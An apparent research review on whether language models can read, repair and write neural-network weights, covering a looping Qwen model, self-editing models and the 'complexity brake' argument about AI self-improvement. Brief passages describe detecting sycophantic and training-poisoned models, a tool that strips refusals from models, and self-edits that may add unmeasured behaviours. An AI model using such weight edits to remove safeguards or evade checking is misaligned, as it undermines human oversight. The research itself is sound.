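Reordering the hidden units made little difference (6 of 8 attempts were correct), even though Claude has no built-in equivariance. This is probably because Claude reasoned from the inputs and outputs, whose order is fixed.

Claude did much worse when a network's shape matched that of a famous task. Kundu trained networks on four standard control problems and padded them with unused inputs and outputs to give them all the same shape. This happened to be the shape of LunarLander, one of the four, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. A second padding accidentally matched the shape of another benchmark, and Claude named that one in 21 of 28. It was right in all seven attempts that mentioned unused inputs. In one of them,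 it reasoned that an unused input receives no gradient, so its weights must still have the pattern from random initialization. It counted six inputs without that pattern and concluded that the task was Acrobot.

The text models gave the same kind of result. Kundu trained three of them, on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English, and removed the layers that show which character is which. Claude answered "English" in 15 of 15 runs, with a confidence of only 0.3 to 0.4. It had a good clue in its own estimate that the Python model used 75 to 100 different characters and the other two 26 to 38. Astra did better on the MIT group's similar models, though with a stated confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. Claude's default answer for the image generators was handwritten digits, which it gave in 11 of 21 runs on models that draw circles, squares or triangles.

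### The relabelled and the shuffled network

Ahmed tested directly whether Claude works out what a network's outputs mean or remembers it. The networks were image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude received all the weights as text, without tools, dataset names or class names.

Claude easily identified CIFAR-10 as the training dataset of two classifiers, with 90% and 92% confidence. It had noticed that the weights into outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differ systematically from those into outputs 2 to 7. In CIFAR-10's standard class order, the first group are vehicles and the second are animals.

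Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one classifier so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which didn't change its accuracy. Claude found the new group but wrote that the clusters matched the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. If Claude had followed the visual features through the network to the outputs, the numbering wouldn't have mattered.

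In another control, Ahmed scrambled the values within each list of weights, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 7.78%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Claude correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, and its confidence fell to 45%. But it still answered CIFAR-10 and didn't notice that the weights were scrambled. In Kundu's tests, Claude recognized all ten untrained networks, often from the exact scale of their random starting values. That clue doesn't help with a scrambled network, which keeps the values of a trained one.

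Claude's calculations on individual layers were often good. The running averages in a batch normalization layer start at a known value, and by default each training step keeps 90% of the old average. After three steps, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains. Claude found averages near 0.729 in one network and correctly concluded that it had trained for about three steps.

Claude's errors came when it interpreted such findings. One classifier sorted satellite images into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude found a feature that responds to dark green and correctly linked it to output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" when it stands for trees. Claude was 70% confident that the network classified animal photographs.

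Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs with one model. Claude also had no calculator, and working through 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be infeasible for any reader. The experiments show only how Claude answered under these conditions, and it could well do better with code.

### Finding parts inside a network

The best evidence that general-purpose models can read trained weights comes from copying heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "ab" appeared earlier and the current character is "a", the copying head attends to the earlier "b" and makes "b" more likely as the next character. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous character to each position. The copying head then attends to positions where that information matches the current character.

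Researchers can find such pairs without running the model by multiplying the heads' weight matrices together to see which earlier heads feed into which later ones. Elhage and colleagues published this method in 2021. Astra's answers matched the heads that the MIT group had measured by running the models, with no false positives in any of the three. Claude, working in a Python session where it was not allowed to run the network, named the measured copying head in all 15 runs. It usually also named two or three weaker heads on the Python and English models, but every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out.

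Kundu's prompt did not suggest the method. The answer can be checked against a measurement, and a guess based on famous datasets would not produce it, because the relevant head was in a different position in each model. However, the method is a human technique that both models had presumably learned from the literature. Maier remarks that this fits poorly with the MIT group's suggestion that Astra exceeds what we would expect from people.

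The two studies got different results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Both used pairs of fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, in which one copy repeats whatever answer the user suggests. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic copy from the weights in all four attempts. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it wrote, it identified the sycophantic copy in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

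Claude succeeded in six of six attempts from the weights alone. It computed how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3", and picked the model that copies them more. But Kundu had given it the table that links weights to vocabulary, and it's unclear whether Astra had this. The test also covered only three pairs of models, and the difference was unusually easy to see because half the training data used such labels.

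### Known controllers translated into weights

Astra wrote each working network in a single reply. Its network for a simple grid version of Breakout averaged 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network that the MIT group trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Astra's Asterix network roughly matched the PPO baseline (53.2 against 55.2), and its Seaquest network reached about 60% of the baseline's score.

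Its Go network has about 1.5 million weights. When written without any practice games, it won 54% to 55% of games against each of two small trained networks, but only 26% to 43% against a trained network of its own size. With 50 batches of practice games, it won 70% to 79% against that same network.

Astra did this by designing a program and translating it into weights. For Breakout, the program calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. For Go, it tracks which groups of stones are close to capture.

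Kundu's replication shows in detail how such a translation works. One of his tasks was CartPole, in which a cart has to move left or right to keep a pole upright. Claude wrote a network that computes

s = 1.0·(cart position) + 1.7·(cart speed) + 19·(pole angle) + 3.5·(pole's turning speed)

and pushes right if s is positive and left if it is negative. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans right by 0.05 radians. If the pole is swinging back at 0.2 radians per second, s is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, and the cart pushes right. If the pole is swinging back at 0.3, s is −0.10, and the cart already pushes left to slow it down. This is a textbook controller, and Claude needed only six nonzero weights out of 4,610 to implement it. The network got the maximum score of 500.

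Repairs worked in the same way. In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to swing back and forth to reach the top. Kundu trained a network on this task, but it learned to push right all the time and never reached the top in 1,024 episodes. Claude correctly diagnosed this from the weights and one recorded episode. Its fix turned one hidden unit into a direction detector, tanh(1000·speed), which is close to 1 when the car moves right and close to −1 when it moves left. It also made the network push in the direction of motion. All five attempts succeeded in at least 99.9% of episodes.

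Claude replaced the learned behaviour here instead of correcting it. Nine of its ten repairs, on MountainCar and a lunar-landing task, switched the trained units off, and the tenth overrode them. The repaired landers implement a controller that Claude recalled from memory and that ships with the simulation software. Astra's less drastic repair of the driving network added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path gets the car over the ramp and then switches off, and the trained network drives from there.

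Claude did poorly on tasks where it knew no good formula. On Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing up, the networks it wrote in one reply were clearly worse than one trained for just 100,000 steps. Practice helped a lot. With up to 25 batches of 32 practice episodes, its lunar lander network scored 277.4, beating both the built-in controller (256.6) and a network trained for 10 million steps (266.1). It chose the same action as the built-in controller only 67% of the time, so Claude had moved beyond what it remembered. Claude learned this by watching the network play, not from the weights.

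Translating a program into weights correctly without testing it takes skill. But Goedecke points out that people have also done it by hand, and Maier notes that the MIT study lacks an obvious baseline, the same program written as ordinary code. In Kundu's Go experiment, a simple scripted bot beat the equal-sized trained network in 42% of games, so Claude's 85% to 87% against that network is a much weaker result than Astra's against a network trained on 28 times as many games.

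### How Astra stopped Qwen from looping

The largest experiment in the MIT study is the only one that improved a trained language model. The MIT group ran Qwen3.5-0.8B in thinking mode, in which the model can write out long reasoning before it answers, and cut off each answer at 32,768 tokens. The unedited model hit that limit on 93% of the MATH-500 problems, mostly because it was repeating itself.

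Astra worked as follows:

1. **Diagnosis.** It had a Python session with the model's weights and a budget of batches of practice problems. In its early practice runs, 85 of the first 96 answers ran to the token limit.
2. **Comparison.** It wrote four pairs of texts, each with one that looped and one that didn't, and looked for the difference between them in the model's hidden state.
3. **Location.** It traced the difference to one direction in the hidden state, which the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 were writing.
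4. **Edit.** In each of the two MLPs, it subtracted that direction from the outgoing weights of 64 units. Each unit writes 1,024 numbers, so this changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

The standard form of such an edit can be shown with two numbers instead of 1,024. Suppose the looping direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a unit's outgoing weights are (1, 1). The unit writes 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 in the looping direction. Subtracting 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12) from the weights leaves (0.16, −0.12), which writes 0.6·0.16 − 0.8·0.12 = 0 in that direction. The edit doesn't change what the unit writes in perpendicular directions.

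The MIT group ran Astra once at each of three budgets. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions:

| Version | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited with 10 batches | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| Edited with 25 batches | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
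| Edited with 50 batches | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

The mathematics score jumped only when the loops stopped. The 25-batch edit was worse than the 10-batch edit at following instructions. Each budget had only one run, so the large gap between 25 and 50 batches could be mostly luck.

The MIT group also tried Gemma 3 270M, which hits its token limit on only 8.5% of answers. They tested Astra with four budgets of up to 50 batches, and Gemma's score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This is a good control because a method that added mathematical ability should have helped Gemma too.

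Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same thing. Heretic, an open-source tool, removes refusals from language models in a similar way, by comparing hidden states with and without the unwanted behaviour and then removing the difference. The simplest response is that Astra did the work itself, including the diagnosis. In Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), McCallef describes a test that roughly separates the diagnosis from the rest of the work. Nathan Barry recast the edit as a linear program, a standard optimization method. Barry's version scored 51.7% to Astra's 50.9% while changing only about 16,290 weights, but it used the layers and the direction Astra had picked. With a direction Barry chose, it scored 47.8%. So finding the direction required no special insight, at least for someone who already knew that the problem was looping.

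### Claude's edit and the temperature control

Kundu repeated this experiment on the same model with the same benchmarks and sampling settings. Claude's edits worked at every budget:

| Version | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Edited with 10 batches | 51.4% | 67.4% | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| Edited with 25 batches | 55.2% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% |
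| Edited with 50 batches | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% |
| Only the temperature part of the 50-batch edit | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% |

Claude may have had an advantage over Astra, because Kundu's practice tool returned the average values inside each layer, separately for answers that finished and answers that didn't. But Claude never removed a looping direction. It considered doing so in one run, but decided not to because the difference between the two groups also reflected how hard the problems were. It changed the output end of the model instead.

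A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(logit ÷ temperature), so a higher temperature makes the choice more random. Claude multiplied the weights of the final normalization layer by 0.6 or 0.68, which multiplies every logit by the same factor. With the temperature at 0.6, a factor of 0.6 has the same effect as raising the temperature to 1.0. If the logit for "Wait" is 1 higher than another token's, "Wait" is 5.3 times as likely as that token before the edit and 2.7 times as likely after it. Claude itself described the edit in these terms.

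The 50-batch edit also lowered the logits for "Wait", because the looping answers kept repeating it, and raised the logit for the marker that ends the thinking. In total it changed 6,144 weights, about a twentieth as many as Astra.

To separate these effects, Kundu evaluated the model with only the normalization change. This change accounted for 28% to 35% of the gain on MATH-500, about half of the gain on GSM8K and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Changing one number in the sampling settings has nearly the same effect without editing any weights. The difference is that the edit also strengthens a penalty on repeated tokens. The token changes added 29 to 37 points on MATH-500.

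The edited models finish their answers less reliably than their scores suggest. Only 1% to 7% of their answers ended in repetition, but 29% to 39% still reached the token limit during long reasoning that didn't repeat. Every MATH-500 answer that the unedited model finished was correct, so its score of 6.7% measured how often it stopped and was a poor measure of its mathematical ability. On Gemma, Claude had 25 batches and the score went from 9.2% to 8.3%, a change within the margin of error.

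Two general-purpose models, given the same broken model, both found the fault but fixed it in different places. This makes the evidence that they can diagnose faults more convincing, because the result did not depend on one lucky run or one model. It also shows that the fault was easy to fix, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of skill.

### The audit of the decoding settings

The baseline of 7.9% depends on how the model runs. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, was among the first to report a sixfold gain. On 3 November, the day after the study came out, a GitHub user posted an audit in the MIT group's repository. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) covered it two days later, and Novaknown gives the details.

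The auditor first reproduced the baseline, which scored 7.2%, with 93.1% of answers (about 1,860 of 2,000) reaching the token limit. He then ran the same unedited model with the same limit but with thinking mode off, which is how its developers ship it. It scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how answers are counted, and only 6 of 2,000 answers reached the limit. Astra's edited model scored 48.1%, which is within that range.

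The MIT group replied that the setting it tested, in which the model loops, was reasonable, and that turning thinking off raises the score without fixing the weights. This is a fair reply, but Qwen's developers warn that this model is prone to loops in thinking mode, and a user who wanted better answers could have used their default setting.

Sources also disagree about the settings within thinking mode. Novaknown reports that the developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 and, for competition mathematics, a limit of 81,920 tokens. The MIT group used 0.6 and 32,768. Kundu describes 0.6 as the developers' setting for reasoning benchmarks. In Kundu's first test, the unedited model scored 19.6% at a temperature of 1.0, so the temperature explains some of the low baseline but far from all of it.

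Jonathan Coletti ran Astra's edited model in both modes:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited by Astra | 50.2% | 43.6% |

With thinking off, the edit made the model slightly worse, by 2.2 points on MATH-500 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3). The two best results are 4.4 points apart, which is a more realistic estimate of the practical gain than the headline 40 points. Claude's 58.1% suggests that a repaired thinking mode can beat the default by more than 4.4 points, but no one has compared the two under the same grading scheme.

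### The forecast and the evidence for it

The MIT group predicts language models that "deliberately reason about their weights" will soon optimize neural networks directly. It says formulas such as Adam and Muon encode only simple human assumptions, and that a language model could replace them.

Maier sorts the eight experiments by strength of evidence. The solid results, measured over many trials, are the repaired driving network, the written game and Go networks, and the Qwen edit. The weaker ones rest on a few correct answers: four games, three shapes, three languages and three pairs of models. He considers the copying heads the strongest part of the reading experiments because the group checked them against measurements. He treats Astra's descriptions of its own reasoning as weak evidence.

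The solid results support the forecast least. The written networks carry out programs that Astra designed, so they are weak evidence of whether it understands weights that training produced. The Qwen edit improved a trained model, but by removing an obstacle. For the forecast to come true, language models would have to make many different edits that add abilities. The MIT study has tested that only on Gemma so far, and the attempt failed. The self-editing model that Fan and colleagues tested is a partial counterexample, since its best edit raised its mathematics score.

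Willison distinguishes what a language model can work out from raw weights without tools from what it can do with code and test runs. Astra gave its game answers without tools, but when it edited Qwen it could try a change and measure the result. Working this way resembles ordinary experimentation, in which a model's programming skill matters at least as much as its ability to interpret numbers.

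A follow-up project, *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim, 2026), gives language models a larger role but still uses gradient descent. A language model writes a program that fills large tables with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text. These tables make up over 97% of the new model's stored bytes, and training does not change them. Gradient descent then trains a network of 103 million weights that reads the tables.

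The resulting model reached a perplexity of 46.4 on unseen web text, against 52.1 for a parameter-matched model without tables. Kim estimates that making the network 1.5 times larger would give about the same improvement. New facts go into a separate layer without training, and after 10,000 of them the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions correctly. The language model writes code that counts things in a text, without reasoning about individual weights. The counts become the weights, so a person can say exactly what each stored number means. Gradient descent trained the rest of the model, and nobody can describe those weights in this way.

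## Does changing weights for the better require comprehending them?

The best-known argument that the complexity of intelligence will keep progress slow is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. Ray Kurzweil and other futurists expected machines to surpass all human abilities within decades. Allen and Greaves replied that faster computers would not be enough, because the software would require a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They argued that understanding comes ever more slowly, because each step deeper into a natural system usually takes more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories than the last. They called this the complexity brake.

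They also argued, in an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. A checkpoint resembles such a diagram, since it lists every weight without any explanation of what the weights do. But anyone can copy and run a checkpoint, and so get the network's full behaviour without understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, similarly objected that brain scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand.

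In AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary of the argument, there are three routes to the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Neural network researchers took the last route and got working systems without a detailed account of either brains or weights. So the brake needs restating before it applies to them:

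1. An AI that improves itself has to improve its weights.
2. Improving weights requires comprehending them.
3. Comprehension of such a complex object comes slowly.
4. So self-improvement is slow.

Premise 3 is plausible but not certain. *The Complexity Brake*, a post on Arnold Kling's blog, quotes Allen and Greaves contrasting the brain, where evolution shaped every structure for a particular job, with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. A large language model is somewhere in between, because its blocks follow one short design but training gives each of them different weights.

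It is hard to find anyone who asserts premise 2 outright for neural networks. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, still expects the complexity brake to hold, but because AI research is difficult, not because weights are difficult to read. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Self-WSP*. They had a small language model edit its own weights, found that its successes came mostly from search, and call closing the gap to understanding the main challenge ahead. For Ahmed, an edit may come from search and still be a real improvement.

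### Four grades of comprehension

Part of the disagreement is about the word "comprehension", which covers several abilities. The grades below count only what a method can express in a checkable form, so they may miss useful knowledge that a network has but can't express.

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| None | The method's output makes no claim about what any part of the target computes |
| Statistical prediction | It predicts a property of new networks better than chance, but patterns in the numbers could be enough for this |
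| Partial recovery | It identifies a part or a computation, and running the network confirms it |
| Predictive account | It explains what the parts do, well enough to predict what an edit will change and leave alone |

The claim that changing −2 to −1 in the XOR network will produce "or" passes the last test. A high score alone doesn't determine the grade, because the language model in *Weight Oracles* reached 45% without needing the weight matrices.

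The clearest case of a predictive account is in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, by Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute. They gave the Breakout network that Astra had written to two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other Astra, and asked each to translate it into Python. The agents could analyse the weights with code but couldn't run the network or the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The agents also agreed that two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. From this, a person could predict that deleting the four landing units would leave the paddle without a target.

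This network was unusually easy to read because Astra had made only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero, whereas a network that learns the game by reinforcement learning uses nearly all of them. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes written game networks as "programs in network form". When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the games work. The evidence for a predictive account therefore comes from networks that already contained a short program.

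Predicting one edit's effect isn't enough for this grade of comprehension. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour (weights θ₊) and another to show its opposite (weights θ₋). The difference d = θ₊ − θ₋ is a direction in weight space. Adding a multiple of d to the model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting one weakens it. The researchers used this to reduce sycophancy, and they could predict the effect without knowing what any individual weight does.

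| Method | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, Adam, Muon | None | They turn slopes into updates by a fixed formula |
| Learned optimizers | None | Two weights with the same inputs get the same update, whatever they do in the target |
| Growth operators | None | Stacking repeats layers without any account of them |
| Hypernetworks | None | They output weights without a description of what the weights do |
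| Generative models of checkpoints | Statistical prediction | They learn where working weights lie, and several mostly reproduce their training examples |
| Networks that predict accuracy from weights | Statistical prediction | Simple layer statistics often do nearly as well |
| *Weight Oracles* | Statistical prediction for backdoors, partial recovery for simulation | It predicted small transformers' outputs with 99.0% accuracy, with ordinary code combining the steps |
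| Language models reading trained networks | Partial recovery | The copying heads they named matched measurements |
| Language models reading networks that language models wrote | Predictive account | The Breakout programs matched every tested state |

### Improvement without comprehension

Ordinary gradient descent, which is how today's language models got nearly all their abilities, is already a counterexample to premise 2.

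Methods that rely on comprehension also do worse than gradient descent in direct comparisons. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without access to any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops, and its networks averaged 50% accuracy. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%, and a trained network of the same architecture scored about 97%. The agents in *WeightBench* (2026) read small networks well, but none of their repairs to a language model came close to a fix fitted by gradients.

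A defender of premise 2 could reply that the gradient predicts how a small edit to each weight will affect the loss, though it doesn't explain why. Random guessing doesn't use even this prediction, so it is a cleaner test.

**Neural Thickets.** Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to all the weights of pretrained language models and measured how often this improved them. They define the solution density as

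δ(m) = P( s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m )

where θ is the list of pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, m is the required gain, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in these experiments. If one guess in a million works, 5,000 guesses have about a 0.5% chance of finding a success. If one in a thousand works, the chance is 99.3%.

Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density of nearby improvements rose steadily with model size. Most random changes hurt the small models, while the large models had many improvements close to their existing weights. Gan and Isola call such a dense group of improvements a thicket.

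The training method RandOpt builds on this. It tries thousands of random weight changes in parallel, scores each on a small training set, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. On models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat evolution strategies and the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, with equal training compute. Choosing 50 candidates out of 5,000 takes only about 400 bits, as much as 50 characters of text, so almost all of the ability must already have been in the pretrained weights.

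Voting, which also improves the other methods, explains part of RandOpt's success, and better formatting explains another part. On GSM8K, with a 3-billion-weight model, 19.0 points of the gain came from answers that had been right but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems the original model had got wrong. RandOpt fails on networks without pretraining and gave no gain on a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights.

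**A model that edits itself.** Ling and colleagues tested premise 2 on the looping model that Astra had repaired, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model received a list of its 318 editable tensors, its results on practice questions, and statistics and sample values from one or two of the tensors. It then proposed an edit, and a fixed program kept it if the model answered enough additional questions correctly. The best run raised GSM8K accuracy from 11.8% to 62.2%. Runs that Ling and colleagues had picked in advance gained 24.7 points on average.

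The model's explanations were mostly worthless. For the edit behind a version that scored 61.0%, it read that one tensor had a mean of −1.979, multiplied another tensor by that number, and explained that it was undoing an accidental multiplication by it, which would actually require division. Another explanation consisted entirely of "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer. The first layer received 62% of the model's valid edits when the list was in layer order, but 2.9% when the order was random.

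Random edits under the same rules as the random-order runs did just as well as the model's own edits on GSM8K (32.8% against 31.9%). On MATH-500, random edits produced no improvement with the same budget, while the model's own reached 17.3%, so its proposals were somewhat better than chance. Ling and colleagues did not run this control with the layer-order list, which produced the largest gains.

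This is a weak test of general improvement, because almost every newly correct answer was one the original model never finished. Any edit that stops the model from looping can raise the score a lot.

### Where human understanding comes in

People choose the loss, the data and the architecture, and they worked out the symmetries that equivariant networks respect. Much of the performance of Celo2, a learned optimizer, came from parts that people designed. A sceptic can therefore argue that these methods still depend on human comprehension but make it less visible.

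*Tree-Ising* (Salloum and Ali, 2026) turns Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B into a fixed recipe that uses no language model. The recipe compares the model's hidden states on looping and productive text to find a direction associated with looping. A solver then chooses which weights to flip in sign or multiply by a power of two, so that two layers write less of that direction while changing little else. The edited model scored 54.6% on MATH-500, against 51.7% for Astra's edit in the same evaluation. But Salloum and Ali designed the recipe after studying Astra's logs, and it reuses Astra's two layers. The solver can choose the edits without understanding the model because the diagnosis is already built into its objective.

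Human direction also matters in AI research more broadly. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who was about to join OpenAI, told Der Spiegel (2026) in June that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

This objection supports the weaker premise that improvement requires understanding something, but not premise 2, because people here understand the training process, which is far smaller than the weights it produces. A person can read a training program, but nobody has a comparable account of hundreds of billions of weights.

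### Cheaper results or new abilities

Another reply is that methods that work without comprehension only reach known results with less compute. This is largely true of the methods that bypass ordinary training. Grown networks usually end up about as good as networks trained from scratch, and most adapters generated from documents do worse than putting the document in the prompt. The random changes in *Neural Thickets* tend to improve a model on one task and make it worse on others. Gan and Isola leave open how far guessing can extend the original model's abilities, and their gains level off with more guesses and larger models.

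Gradient descent improves weights without comprehending them, and it regularly produces abilities that no earlier network had. Lower cost also matters for self-improvement, since a laboratory can spend the savings on more training.

### Speed and safety

Comprehending weights may not be necessary to improve them, but it could make improving them faster. Astra's two edits to the looping model support this. One set 256 columns of a matrix to zero, and the model then scored 22.0% on GSM8K in Ling and colleagues' evaluation, no better than with the best single random edit (22.3%). The other removed a direction that Astra had found by comparing looping and normal text, and the model scored 66.9%. The small model's own edits came close to this score, but only in the best of many runs, in a study with 11,580 proposals.

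A diagnosis can also be reused. The Tree-Ising recipe used 4 forward-pass requests and cost about $0.90, while Astra's search used 50 requests and cost $312. On Qwen3.5-2B, the recipe chose which layers to edit without a reference edit and raised GSM8K accuracy from 21.6% to 69.4%.

In practice, editing weights combines diagnosis with trial and error. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) includes a search log in which an editor traced a model's failures to one layer. Its first edit there made the model worse, but an edit to a different column helped. In a matched test, the unedited model solved 6 of 48 problems, the edited model solved 20, and an ablation control solved 4.

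The case for requiring comprehension is stronger when the goal is safety. In Ling and colleagues' runs with the randomly ordered list, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate validation questions. They also warn that self-editing may introduce behaviours that a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure. Reading weights is not yet a reliable way to check for such behaviours. When Goworek and colleagues gave Astra only the weights, it identified a small language model poisoned in training in all 10 runs and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts, but it could not determine what the harmful behaviour was or what triggered it.

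But if comprehension is needed only for safety, premise 4 doesn't follow. Self-improvement could then be fast, and people would have trouble checking the results.

### Improving the code and data instead

Premise 1 is also doubtful, because an AI can improve its successor without working on any weights directly. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts building a new system as self-improvement. His examples of AI already helping with AI research include learned optimizers, a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, and agents that write training code and run experiments. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own fine-tuning data and choose training settings, then updated its weights by ordinary fine-tuning.

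The brake can still apply to this route, and Lambert argues that it does. He says agents are good at improving a single measure, such as the loss on a test set, while the best researchers balance many at once. He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents, because similar models propose similar ideas and people still control the compute. These claims are about how research works, and their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone can read weights.

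Weights could still matter for the speed of each round of self-improvement. Ord shows that capabilities can't grow without limit in a finite time unless the time each round takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a new large model takes weeks or months, but the Tree-Ising recipe ran in 31 minutes. If edits like this could add abilities rather than remove a fault, comprehending weights could determine how fast self-improvement goes, and premise 3 would matter again.

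## The distance to improving a frontier-scale network

A fast edit to a small model that loops is useful, but improving the strongest current models in the same way would matter far more. Nobody has published a case of that, and it is unclear how far current methods are from doing it and what stands in the way.

### What would count

Another network's output (weights, an adapter, updates or an edit) would have to make a network with hundreds of billions of weights measurably more capable than the best existing method does, or let it be trained with much less compute than that method needs. Beating the best existing method is the hard part. An edit has to beat fine-tuning with the same compute, a learned optimizer has to beat a well-tuned Muon, and a learned growth map has to beat stacking. Beating the unmodified network isn't enough, because ordinary fine-tuning usually does that too. The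 comparison should also include the compute for training the generator or the optimizer, unless many users share it.

The largest network that a hypernetwork has adapted appears to be an image model with 80 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active at a time. In *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026), Tencent's HY team trained a generator with 8.11 billion weights that takes an image and an editing instruction and outputs a LoRA adapter for that one request. People compared the adapted and unmodified models side by side, and judged the results equal in 87.0% of cases, preferred the adapted model in 9.5% and the unmodified one in 3.5%. If a tie counts as half a win, the adapted model won 53.0%.

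In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, add new attention heads and MLP units to the existing layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of changing its weights. Nearly all of these additions sit behind gates that output exactly zero unless the prompt has the form of the task. The agent could run the model 50 times, on up to 512 prompts each time, and used no backpropagation.

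The agent wrote modules for six of the 24 subtasks in this version of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. The model's score rose from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 of a model from the same family with 7 billion weights. Perfect scores on the six subtasks would have added 21.37 points, so the modules achieved nearly all of the possible gain. The scores on the other 18 subtasks did not change.

### The largest results so far

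| Method | Largest target network | What the method produced | Gain | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metanetworks that edit weights | Image classifiers with 11 million weights | All the weights left after pruning | Saves about 10 to 200 training steps | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Hypernetworks | Image model with 80 billion weights | An adapter with 0.72 billion weights | A win rate of 53.0% in human comparisons, with each tie counted as half a win | The unmodified model |
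| Graph hypernetworks | Language model with 774 million weights | All starting weights | Perplexity of 24.08 instead of 32.41 after training | Random starting weights |
| Generative models of checkpoints | Image classifiers with about 200 million weights | All weights | None, but accuracy within a few tenths of a percent | Ordinary training |
| Learned optimizers | Language model with 8 billion weights | Every weight update | None, because training was unstable | Untuned Adafactor |
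| Growth with a learned map | Language model with 1.1 billion weights | All starting weights | A speedup of 48.6%, against 49.1% for stacking | Training from scratch |
| Growth by stacking | Language model with 560 billion weights | All starting weights | Not measured at this size | Nothing at this size |
| Language models that edit weights | Language model with 27 billion weights | Changes to existing weights | Accuracy of 63.8% instead of 57.2% | The unedited model |
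| Language models that add weights | Language model with 1.5 billion weights | New attention heads and MLP units | A score of 41.05 instead of 19.95 | The unmodified model |

No row meets the standard. Only stacking has reached frontier scale, and its starting weights come from a copying rule that people wrote, not from a network.

Networks that generate weights produce a smaller share of the target's weights as the target grows. They have output complete sets of weights for targets with fewer than a billion parameters, but for an 80-billion-parameter model the generated adapter is less than 1% of the model. The gains are large compared with random starting weights or an unmodified network, but they mostly vanish compared with ordinary training or a good hand-written rule.

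### Producing a trillion weights

The Tencent generator has about 11 weights for every adapter weight it outputs. At that ratio, a generator would need about 900 billion weights to output all 80 billion weights of the image model.

The ratio isn't fixed, since a small generator can run many times and output a chunk of weights each time. But its total output can't contain more information than its weights and input do. LoGAH's hypernetwork, with 2.5 million weights, could generate 774 million only because each output matrix had a low rank, and the result was just a starting point for training. A frontier-scale model stores a great deal of knowledge in its weights, and a much smaller generator would need a source for that knowledge. Kim's program, which fills most of a small language model with word statistics, gets those statistics by processing 31.8 billion tokens of text. Adapters and edits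 avoid the problem because the original weights already hold the knowledge.

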